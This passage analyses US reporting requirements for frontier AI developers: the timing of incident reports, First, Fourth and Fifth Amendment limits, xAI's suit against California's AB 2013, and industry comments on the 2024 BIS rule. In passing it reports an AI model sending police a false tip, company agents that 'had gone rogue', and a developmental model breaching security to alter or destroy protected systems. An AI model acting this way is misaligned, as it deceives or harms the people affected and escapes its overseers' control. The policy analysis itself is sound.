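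A requirement to report "immediately" still needs a starting point. In the Philadelphia case, the model sent the false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police were notified in early October. The notice came more than two months after the tip, but perhaps a week or two after detection. A company can't report what it hasn't found, so a workable rule would count from detection and separately require the company to look for such incidents.

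Hoefer also notes that companies have a reason to hold back, because a regulator, a prosecutor or someone suing the company could use a candid report of what failed, who knew about it and when. A company that expects this will be tempted to finish its own investigation before reporting and to let its lawyers write the account.

The task force may have tried to address this in November. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The item relies on an unnamed official and dates the meeting both to a Thursday and to 14 November, which was a Saturday, so its account is plausible but weakly supported. If the item is right, officials called the reports voluntary about five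 weeks after telling companies they were not optional.

Such advice would protect companies only as far as each agency chose to follow it, and it could not stop states or people harmed by a model from suing. Ferguson's position would also make the advice harder to trust, because he helps lead the task force that wants candid reports from Anthropic and OpenAI and chairs the agency that has subpoenaed both companies about their safety incidents.

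## Could the US Constitution bar compelled reports?

The Constitution would probably allow a law requiring AI developers to give the government confidential, factual reports on training runs. Developers would have a much better chance of defeating a demand for their opinions about risk, a surprise inspection, or the publication of secrets that officials had promised to keep. They could raise constitutional objections even if Congress had clearly authorised the reports, because a statute can't override the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches or the Fifth Amendment's rule that the government must pay for private property it takes.

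No developer appears to have brought a constitutional challenge against a frontier AI law like California's SB 53. The closest case is xAI's suit against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. But that suit is about public disclosure, and much of the case law on confidential reports concerns charities, social media and drug prices.

### Compelled speech

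The First Amendment gives people and companies a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. How strictly courts review a rule depends on the kind of speech involved. If a law makes someone express a particular message, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it, and few laws pass this test. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary.

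The easiest test for the government to meet comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because it compelled only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of the service. Such a rule is valid if it is reasonably related to the government's purpose, which was originally to prevent deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

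In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the court declined to apply Zauderer to a notice about abortion. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and the subject was plainly controversial. Unlicensed centres had to announce that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The court thought this requirement would probably fail even under Zauderer, because California had not shown a real problem that justified the burden. It added that it was not questioning factual disclosures about commercial products.

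The number of operations in a training run is at least as factual as a lawyer's fee terms, and it concerns the developer's own work. A law that made the developer declare its model a threat to humanity would be much closer to the law in NIFLA. Neither case settles how to treat a report that only officials will read.

### Reports that only officials see

A compelled report can violate the First Amendment even if the government is supposed to keep it confidential. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities send the state attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the names secret, but the court held that donors might stop giving if officials knew who they were. It required the state to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to an important interest. California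 collected donor forms from tens of thousands of charities a year and hardly ever used them to start an investigation. The foundation had also found nearly 2,000 of the forms on the attorney general's public website.

That case was about freedom of association, so it has little bearing on a requirement to report how many chips a company has. It would matter if a non-profit laboratory had to name its donors in a report. The case also shows that a government may struggle to defend collecting information just in case it proves useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected its 2024 rule to reach 15 companies at most, which would have made the rule easier to defend, but the Commerce Department's failure to explain what it would do with the reports would have made it harder.

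Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are a greater threat to AI reporting requirements. In NetChoice v. Bonta, an internet trade group challenged a California law that required online businesses to assess the risks of new features children were likely to use, and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. California argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the reports were confidential. The court disagreed and kept the requirement blocked. It applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses give opinions on what might harm children and, in effect, act as censors for the state.

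In X Corp. v. Bonta, the owner of X, formerly Twitter, challenged AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. According to Midpage's case summary, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the trial judge had upheld these reports under Zauderer, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but not that its opinions on politically charged subjects were. In a passage reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the court explained that writing such opinions into a company policy does not make them commercial speech. An AI developer could make the same argument about views on acceptable risk that it has written into a safety framework.

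A year later, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Koh (2025) gave the most careful treatment so far of compelled reports to government. Her opinion for a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. If a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price rises by 10% or more in a year, the manufacturer must report its costs, sales, profits and reasons for the increase. The state publishes most of this but normally withholds trade secrets.

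The drug industry wanted courts to apply strict scrutiny to every such report unless it counted as commercial speech. Oregon wanted strict scrutiny only for reports that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. Koh found Oregon's approach sounder. She read NetChoice and X Corp. as cases about forced opinions and cited two decisions from other appeals courts. In United States v. Sindel (1995), a court rejected a lawyer's claim that a tax form on large cash payments compelled him to speak. In Full Value Advisors v. SEC (2011), the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that made investment managers report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. That court considered only the reports to the agency, not any later publication, and applied a test almost as lenient as the one for ordinary economic regulation.

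Full Value Advisors is the best precedent for a confidential report on a training run. The case concerned facts about a company's own business that it had to report quarterly to a federal agency. The ruling binds federal courts in Washington, D.C., where a developer might well challenge a federal rule.

The position in California is less certain, because the panel did not choose between the two approaches. Oregon's law survived under both. The panel used intermediate scrutiny only because the law could pass it, and did not decide whether an easier test applied. Some readers have missed this. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* treats it as settled that only political or ideological reports face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit. PhRMA (2026), the drug manufacturers' association, told the Supreme Court that the panel had applied intermediate scrutiny to all product-specific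 reports.

Under the industry's approach, a report avoids strict scrutiny only if it is commercial speech. The Oregon reports qualified because they described drugs already on sale and helped buyers negotiate. A secret report on a half-trained AI model doesn't describe a product on sale or help buyers negotiate, so a developer could argue that a confidential filing should face a stricter test than a public label carrying the same number.

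Koh thought results like this were a reason to reject the industry's approach. She pointed out that it would be odd to give a television advertisement less protection than an annual filing with a regulator. Strict scrutiny by default would also endanger the decades-old requirement that charities file tax returns. Most judges would probably find that persuasive. Even if they did not, a requirement to file a brief notice of a large training run might still pass strict scrutiny. Preventing the theft of a model that can attack power grids is a compelling interest, and it is hard to think of a less restrictive way for the government to learn about a run than requiring the developer to report it.

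### Facts and opinions about risk

A company that reports "we used 1.2 × 10^26 operations" or "the model completed 14 of 50 simulated attacks" is stating a fact, while one that reports "the remaining risk is acceptable" is stating an opinion. Many questions in a safety report fall between fact and opinion, such as what the company did about a bad result and why.

The Oregon case supports requiring companies to explain their decisions. The drug manufacturers said that explaining a price increase meant giving an opinion. Koh replied that the factors a company actually considered are a matter of history, and the state had said it would accept an answer as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". By the same logic, officials could ask an AI company which test results led it to delay a release. The third judge, Carlos Bea, dissented on this point because he thought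 the reasons for a price were not commercial speech and the demand for them failed strict scrutiny. A court could therefore still reject a requirement to report even historical reasons.

A requirement that developers report their own assessments of catastrophic risk is harder to defend. NetChoice is the obvious precedent against it, because the law challenged in that case also required companies to assess possible harms and report their conclusions to a state official. SB 53's requirement of regular reports on the risks of internal use could face the same objection.

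The comparison is inexact because the children's law was about harm from online content. Much of that content was lawful speech, so a company that reported a danger was also judging what people could read. Questions about whether a model can help someone make nerve gas, or whether an intruder could copy its weights, are about a product. Manufacturers of medical devices already report injuries linked to them to the Food and Drug Administration, and Koh listed those reports among the common features of modern government. A court would probably let officials ask about weapons and theft, particularly if the law required evidence without making the developer adopt the state's conclusions.

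Questions about disinformation or political bias would be far more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, for the same reason that AB 587 failed. The state attorneys general who objected to Executive Order 14110 feared questions of this kind. A developer would have a strong constitutional objection to such questions even if the Defense Production Act authorized them.

### Searches and inspections

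The Fourth Amendment gives businesses only weak protection against demands for their records. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an order against price fixing. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, rejecting the producers' objection that it was a fishing expedition. It said an agency may check whether companies are obeying the law, even if only out of "official curiosity", provided the demand is authorised, clear and relevant. But it warned that an investigation could be so sweeping and so unrelated to its subject that it exceeded the agency's power.

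In an inquiry into the security of frontier models, a demand to know when a run takes place, where a cluster is located or how the weights are protected would easily meet that standard, but a demand for "all documents concerning the model" might not. Corporations can't claim the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination, so it wouldn't help a developer.

Physical inspection raises a harder constitutional question. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment, but it left the recordkeeping requirement in place.

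If a law made it a crime for a data-centre manager to refuse inspectors who want the training logs immediately, a court would probably strike that part down, because the manager would have no time to go to court first. An AI developer with 30 days to answer written questions would have that time. Officials could avoid the problem by issuing a subpoena, which the company could ask a judge to cancel, or by getting a warrant when they feared that someone would destroy evidence.

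The government can skip these steps in a few closely regulated industries. In Patel the court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car scrapyard. It refused to add hotels, even though cities had licensed them for generations, so a few recent statutes would be unlikely to persuade a court to add AI development.

Recurring reporting requirements can also raise constitutional problems if they are too broad. In Airbnb v. New York City (2019), a federal judge blocked a local law that made home-rental websites hand over data about nearly all their hosts every month. But in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the Supreme Court had upheld a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions. A duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations looks more like the bank rule, because it covers only a small number of unusually large events.

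### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret. The leading case on when the government must pay for one is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. The agency could publish some of the data and use it to judge competitors' applications, and Monsanto argued that this took its property.

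The Supreme Court agreed that the data was property under state law, but the result depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted it. Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably have expected it. From then until September 1978, companies could mark data as a trade secret, and the government promised by law to protect it. Publishing data submitted in those years, or using it for a competitor's benefit, could be a taking. From October 1978, companies knew in advance from a new law how the agency might use and disclose their data, and Monsanto still submitted it in return for permission to sell.

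A promise of confidentiality therefore helps both sides. The secret retains its value as long as officials keep the promise, so the developer loses little or nothing. If officials break it, the developer has the kind of reasonable expectation that Monsanto had for the middle period. Congress could withdraw the promise for future reports, but the government might have to compensate developers if it published the old ones.

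However, the promise of secrecy has to be firm. In the Oregon case, the state could publish a trade secret if the public interest required it, and the panel rejected the manufacturers' claim that every use of this exception would be a taking. Judge Bea agreed on this point because Oregon had long had such an exception, so nobody could reasonably expect absolute secrecy. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, and Oregon had published none of them. The confidentiality clause in section 705 of the Defense Production Act also has an exception, for national defence, and the government could use Bea's reasoning against a developer that sued after a disclosure.

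Congress might not be able to remove developers' expectation of secrecy simply by announcing that it will publish every report. Such notice worked for the later pesticide data because Monsanto was getting something in return, permission to sell a dangerous product. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a government benefit of that kind. Training a model currently requires no federal permission, so a developer could argue that it had received nothing in exchange for its secrets. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the First Circuit also struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients.

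Even a strong takings claim has limited practical value, because the usual remedy against the federal government is compensation afterward, not an order blocking the report. Many developers worry most about theft of their reports from a government computer, but that would probably not count as a taking, since courts generally look for a deliberate government act or its natural result.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

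AB 2013, which California's governor signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering 12 subjects, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether it includes personal information or other people's intellectual property, and how the developer cleaned it. The law exempts some systems used for security, aviation and national defence. It does not require developers to disclose how many operations a training run used.

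xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general and asked a federal judge to suspend the law while the case went on. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company made three constitutional claims. It said that publishing its data sources and methods would destroy its trade secrets without compensation. It said the law compelled speech, and discriminated by viewpoint because legislators wanted to expose biased data. And it called the law too vague, since a developer could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant "100 words or 100 pages".

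The trade secrets claim is the strongest of these. A rival that learned about an unusual source of data could buy the same data, while most chatbot users would have little use for the information. The vagueness claim also has some force, because the law does not define "dataset". The viewpoint claim is weak, because exempting aircraft software does not show that California prefers some opinions over others.

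Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He mainly criticised xAI's lack of detail, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him objecting to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that, on the takings claim, he accepted that dataset details could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. He treated the summaries as commercial speech.

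xAI could still win at trial with better evidence about particular secrets. In the ruling, Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026)), but an injunction at this stage requires showing that success is likely.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California defended the law as serving an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief arguing that the public needs to know more about these systems. Another brief, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summaries to ingredient labels and urged the court to apply Zauderer. It also pointed out that on appeal xAI had dropped its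 argument that the disclosures were controversial or not factual. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

The Supreme Court could change the law. The drug manufacturers asked it in February 2026 to review the Oregon decision, and xAI filed its own brief a month later (Supreme Court docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day*, 2026). The justices have since asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

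### From public disclosure to secret reports

A win for xAI on its trade-secret claim would do little to weaken requirements to report confidentially to the government. xAI argues that a trade secret loses its value once competitors can read it, but they can't read a report that the government keeps confidential. To challenge such a requirement, xAI would need a different argument, such as a real risk that the agency would publish the report or share it with a competitor.

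On speech, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reports that xAI argued the Oregon decision doesn't apply to AB 2013, because the decision covers reports to government and AB 2013 makes companies speak to the public. If the Ninth Circuit accepts this distinction, it could strike down AB 2013 while making requirements for confidential reports easier to defend. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988). It held that North Carolina could not make professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their money reached the charity, but suggested that the state could collect the figures and publish them itself.

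A win for California might give confidential reporting only limited legal support. If the court upheld AB 2013 because consumers benefit from knowing what went into a product they can buy, that reason would not cover a confidential report on an unreleased model. Supporters of confidential reports would benefit more from a ruling that adopted Koh's preferred approach, under which the main question is whether the government is demanding facts or beliefs.

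Reports to a federal agency can become public under the Freedom of Information Act unless an exemption applies. The exemption for confidential business information is fairly broad, particularly when the agency has assured the company that it will keep the information private. This is another reason for a reporting law to promise confidentiality explicitly.

### Sorting a sample report

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100 chips, which would take about 56 days at half of top speed. A law requires it to answer seven questions within 30 days and promises to keep the answers confidential. This is roughly how they would rank, from the safest to the most open to challenge:

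| Item | Sample answer | Best objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and dates | 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 1 March to 26 April | Compelled speech, but purely factual | Valid |
| Cluster | 50,000 chips at one site in Ohio | Location is sensitive | Valid |
| Protection of weights | Nine employees have access; two must approve any copy | Trade secrets, if officials disclose them | Valid |
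| Red-team results | Completed 14 of 50 simulated attacks | Some results involve judgement | Probably valid |
| Training data | Names of suppliers and methods of cleaning | Valuable secrets with a weak link to security | Uncertain |
| Assessment of risk | "We consider the risk of catastrophe acceptable" | Forced opinion, as in NetChoice | Uncertain |
| Political content | The company's definitions of bias and disinformation | Forced opinion, as in X Corp. | Probably invalid |

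The order of the middle rows depends on the purpose of the law. In an inquiry into theft, how the company protects its weights is directly relevant, and the names of its data suppliers hardly matter. Officials worried about biological weapons could reasonably ask whether the data included the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, but they would have trouble explaining why they needed to know who supplied the company with legal documents.

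The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. A law could replace "Is the risk acceptable?" with three narrower questions: what limit the developer set before testing, what the tests found, and whether it went ahead. Officials could judge the risk themselves from the answers, and the developer would have much less basis for claiming that the government had forced it to express an opinion.

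## What did developers and trade groups object to?

The main trade groups that commented on the 2024 rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted fewer reports and stricter confidentiality, but did not ask the government to drop the reports altogether. Several research groups told BIS that the rule was too weak. Leading developers have since become much more open to mandatory rules, and in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed the BIS rule's main requirement, that developers tell the government about a large training run before it starts.

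### The comments of October 2024

CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked BIS to collect reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and to give companies 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024). The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, also proposed one or two reports a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for only one.

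Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market campaign group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that the Defense Production Act (DPA) did not justify indefinite reporting. A less demanding reporting schedule would therefore not have resolved its objections.

Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had mixed views. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, praised BIS for consulting outsiders but worried about volunteers who contribute to open projects. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, agreed in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that the reports would help officials understand the industry's capabilities and weaknesses. It objected to using computation as the trigger for reporting, and to ownership questions that open projects might struggle to answer.

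Support came mainly from groups that work on severe risks from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) backed the quarterly schedule and proposed several pages of extra questions. Chaudhry (2024) made similar requests on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, and Palisade Research also wanted a stronger rule. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would have settled the argument about the DPA.

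### Hours and deadlines

CCIA said that BIS's estimate of about 333 hours a year for each company "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA and the Chamber agreed after consulting their members. The Chamber said a company would need answers from its lawyers and from the teams that run its computing clusters, build and test its models, and forecast customer demand. None of the three offered its own estimate.

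The Center for AI Policy was right that compliance would be cheap compared with building the model. Even if reporting took ten times the estimated hours, or 3,330 hours a year for each company, it would cost about $670,000 at $200 an hour for engineers and lawyers. That is about 0.6% of the roughly $112 million needed to rent H100 chips, at $2 an hour each, for a single run of 10^26 operations.

The trade groups had a better argument about staff time. Only a few people at a developer can describe how it protects its model weights, and answering the government's questions usually takes them away from that security work. Thirty days is also a short time to collect and check answers from five or six teams.

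But their proposed schedules would have made the reports much less useful. If a developer had decided on 20 April to start a 30-day run on 1 May, officials might have waited until mid-August for details of its security under the BIS rule. If companies reported every April and October and had 60 days to answer questions, officials might have waited until mid-December, more than six months after the run ended. With one report each April, they might have waited until June of the following year.

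MIRI proposed that a company that unexpectedly decided to start a reportable run should have to notify BIS promptly, such as within one business week. In the example, BIS would have heard by about 27 April, before the run began. MIRI also pointed out that without such a rule, a developer could wait until just after filing a report to start a risky run. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, likewise asked for reports between quarters to cover sudden breakthroughs. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them.

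A rule could combine these ideas with the industry's request by requiring a brief notice soon after each decision to train and a long questionnaire only once or twice a year. Officials would get earlier warning than under the BIS proposal, and companies would spend less time on paperwork. MIRI might have accepted this, since it seems to have considered six months the longest acceptable gap between full reports.

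CCIA and the Chamber also asked whether a company would have to keep describing a cluster it had already reported. CCIA suggested a short confirmation that the cluster was still running. BIS already planned to let companies report only changes if they had fully answered its January 2024 survey, so it could easily have extended that option to every company.

SIIA warned that BIS might receive more data than it could process. Fifteen companies filing four notices a year would produce only 60, which a small office could read. The detailed answers would take much longer to read, particularly if BIS had accepted Chaudhry's request for all the raw data from red-teaming.

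### Unclear terms and owners of chips

CCIA complained that BIS had not clearly defined a "training run" and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report. The request was fair because the definition could determine whether a developer that trained a model in two stages had crossed the threshold.

Mozilla asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, giving the example of a start-up that discusses a big project without the resources to carry it out. BIS could have chosen an event with a clear date, such as the day a company reserves the chips. For a run costing more than $100 million, somebody has to approve a budget and sign contracts, so the developer should have little trouble finding the date.

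The law firm Steptoe noted that the rule also covered companies that acquired or possessed a large cluster without training anything on it. This bothered cloud providers because they may plan a data centre years ahead without knowing what customers will run there, as the Chamber's mention of demand forecasts shows. However, reaching the threshold would take about 101,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $2.5 billion at an illustrative $25,000 each, so no company would acquire such a cluster without knowing it.

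It is easy to report that a cluster exists but much harder to report what customers do with it, and some supporters of the rule wanted both. MIRI proposed that owners report how much of a cluster's capacity goes to training and how much to running finished models, and acknowledged that providers would have to find out what their customers were doing. It also wanted information about customers below the reporting threshold, in case they were splitting up a run to avoid the rule. Chaudhry proposed a national registry of individual chips in large clusters. The BIS rule contained neither requirement, but cloud providers had reason to worry that a simple duty to report a cluster would become a duty to monitor their customers.

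### A target for spies

SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held data and objected to BIS's plan to collect notices by email. It explained that an intruder who can read the inbox could open even an encrypted attachment if the sender emails the password separately. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would have received the reports.

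SIIA wanted companies to report through a secure portal, like the one software suppliers use to file security statements with the government's cybersecurity agency. It also wanted the information stored in an isolated system with strict limits on access and copying. CCIA asked BIS to publish its security procedures and collect only the information it needed. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but also suggested replacing email with an encrypted file-sharing system. BIS could have accepted all of these requests without weakening the duty to report.

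MIRI argued that sensitive information calls for better protection but should not excuse "insufficient reporting or oversight". It proposed three levels of secrecy. Cybersecurity details, the location of model weights and secret training methods would get the strongest protection. Test results could go to selected agencies, and low-risk general information could circulate more widely.

MIRI's own questions would have made the top level very valuable to a spy, though, who could learn from the answers both how to train a better model and whom to recruit. MIRI wanted companies to report new training techniques, recent efficiency breakthroughs, which staff roles had access to hardware, and details of employees who had recently left.

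Chaudhry's proposal that companies submit raw red-team data raises a similar problem. If a model had given a tester working instructions for making a pathogen, the company would have had to send those instructions to BIS. Chaudhry was right that averages can hide rare but catastrophic results, but officials could have read the most dangerous material at the company's offices and kept only their conclusions.

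Keeping reports secret also conflicts with using them. IAPS suggested that BIS share safety information with other bodies and perhaps become a clearing house for it. BIS would probably need help from biologists and weapons experts elsewhere in government to interpret test results. Each agency that receives a copy is another target for spies, which is a good reason to share the relevant answers rather than whole reports.

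A brief notice of a run is much less dangerous if stolen than a full security report. The thief would learn the run's size and dates, which could help a foreign government choose a target, but not how to get past the developer's defences.

### Leaks to rivals

CCIA and the Chamber also wanted BIS to explicitly exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would. BIS had already promised confidentiality under section 705 of the DPA, but an explicit statement would have taken almost no effort and removed a source of doubt.

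A rival could learn something even from a short notice. If the notice showed that a developer had started a run in May, competitors could guess when to expect a new model. Companies often advertise the size of their biggest clusters but tend to be more careful about individual models. Anthropic, which now supports extensive regulation, would forbid outside evaluators to disclose a model's "architecture, cost, or size". A notice of computing operations would give officials a good idea of the model's cost and size, so confidentiality matters even for the simplest report.

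Secrecy would also limit how BIS could use the information it collected. Mozilla wanted BIS to warn AI companies and open-source projects about software flaws and cyber threats. BIS could describe a flaw without naming the company that reported it, but with fewer than 15 developers in the scheme, competitors might guess which company it was.

### From reports to permission

Some critics feared that reporting would lead to licensing. NetChoice (2024), an internet trade group, told the Commerce Department in the spring that the country did not need "an 'FDA for AI'", referring to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. NetChoice was commenting on the separate proposal about cloud companies' foreign customers, but the same worry applies to the BIS rule.

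The BIS rule gave officials no power to refuse or delay a training run, but NetChoice's fear had some basis because several supporters hoped to go further. MIRI wrote that the information might help the government "prevent or halt dangerous AI development", and wanted companies to explain who could order a shutdown and on what grounds. Chaudhry described controls built into chips that could later enforce a licensing system.

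In its comment, SIIA also asked BIS to focus less on whether companies would "pause" development and to recognise that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release. These requests suggest that BIS's confidential January survey had asked companies when they would stop a project and who could make them do so. Those are reasonable questions about safety plans, but they cover much more than how many chips a company has.

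A report can make a licensing system easier to set up by showing officials which companies to license, but Congress would still have to decide whether to create one.

### Small and open developers

SIIA worried that quarterly reports would burden start-ups, but it also repeated BIS's estimate that the rule would cover at most 15 companies. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's finished model would have had nothing to report. The objection would be stronger if large training runs became cheaper and the reporting threshold stayed the same.

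Mozilla asked BIS to review its thresholds at least every six months to keep the rule focused on the most advanced models. MIRI also wanted regular reviews, but thought the thresholds might need to fall as developers learned to do more with less computation. Regular reviews alone would therefore not have protected small developers.

Open projects raise a different problem because there may be no one clearly in charge. Mozilla described an American volunteer who contributes to a project without knowing who started it, where that person lives or how big the final model will be. The rule applied to individuals as well as companies, so the volunteer might reasonably have wondered whether to file a report.

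In practice, someone has to pay for and operate the chips for a run of 10^26 operations, and a contributor who fixes a few lines of code does neither. BIS could have solved most of the problem by placing the reporting duty on whoever controls the run. Identifying that party would be harder if volunteers trained a model together on machines in many countries, but the rule's requirement for very fast connections shows that BIS had large, tightly linked clusters in mind.

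Once the weights are public, a developer could also answer the Center for Data Innovation's point about ownership more easily, by reporting that anyone can download them. Before release, officials would still have reason to ask who can alter the weights, because an intruder could plant a flaw in a model that thousands of people will later use.

### Falling behind foreign competitors

SIIA said the United States had to avoid falling behind in global competition, and Americans for Prosperity Foundation predicted the rule would "deter innovation". None of the three trade associations identified a training run that a company would cancel, delay or move abroad because of the reports. Given the likely cost of reporting, companies would more plausibly lose a few weeks of engineers' time than a training run.

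BIS also cited competition to justify the rule, noting in the Federal Register (2024) that the DPA links the competitiveness of American industry to national defence. That argument works better for a survey of industrial capacity than for detailed questions about safety tests.

SIIA's request to match foreign rules was more practical. The European Union was then preparing its code of practice, and its notification threshold is one-tenth of the one BIS proposed. An American company selling its largest models in Europe would have to make most of the same calculations anyway. If American and European regulators had accepted the same method and figures, companies would have saved work without hiding anything from officials.

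### How the companies' positions moved

In July 2025, Anthropic supported public transparency but opposed detailed government standards. Axios (2025) quoted it as saying that "rigid" standards would be "especially counterproductive" because model testing methods went out of date within months. Anthropic wanted flexible, lightweight requirements for the largest developers, with a possible cut-off of $100 million in annual revenue. It later endorsed California's SB 53, which requires incident reports and exempts smaller companies from some duties. By December, Anthropic was defending the law as a good balance between safety and flexibility.

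Six months later, Anthropic (2026) took a much tougher position in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It wrote that transparency alone was "not sufficient" and proposed compulsory testing, outside evaluation and a public report on risks every six months. The reports would cover models used only inside a company if they were substantially riskier than its public ones. Companies would give the government detailed security documents on request and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also set out ways for an agency to block dangerous models, such as going to court.

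The six-month interval matches the longer of BIS's planning periods and is close to what CCIA and SIIA had requested, although Anthropic said faster progress might justify more frequent reports. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This protects small companies better than a computing threshold alone. But a new laboratory with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt, however dangerous its model was.

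OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It suggested that, because there were only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

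In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer praised laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). On 9 September, he urged Congress to act before it adjourned and pass mandatory rules for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wanted the rules to apply to a handful of rich laboratories and to exempt start-ups and most open models.

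Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the appeal to OpenAI's fear that AI could speed up its own development, and to incidents in which the company's agents had gone rogue. Lehane also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse. He said the company had reconsidered because its models had recently become much more capable. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* likened the request to the system the European Union had just agreed to scale back.

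OpenAI's position on incident reporting changed over the summer. Its June blueprint called for reports on incidents involving "deployed models", which would leave out a model that escaped during testing. In September, Lehane also wanted developers to promptly notify an organisation if a model under development got past the organisation's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or data. That notice would not go to the government. He supported reporting other serious incidents to the federal government but said OpenAI was still working out which ones to include.

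| Position | Notice of planned runs | Testing | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trade groups, October 2024 | Once or twice a year | Share existing results | No proposal |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | No proposal | By developers and outside evaluators | To government within 15 days |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | No proposal | By CAISI before release | Deployed models |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No proposal | Common tests and independent assessments | Some incidents during development too |

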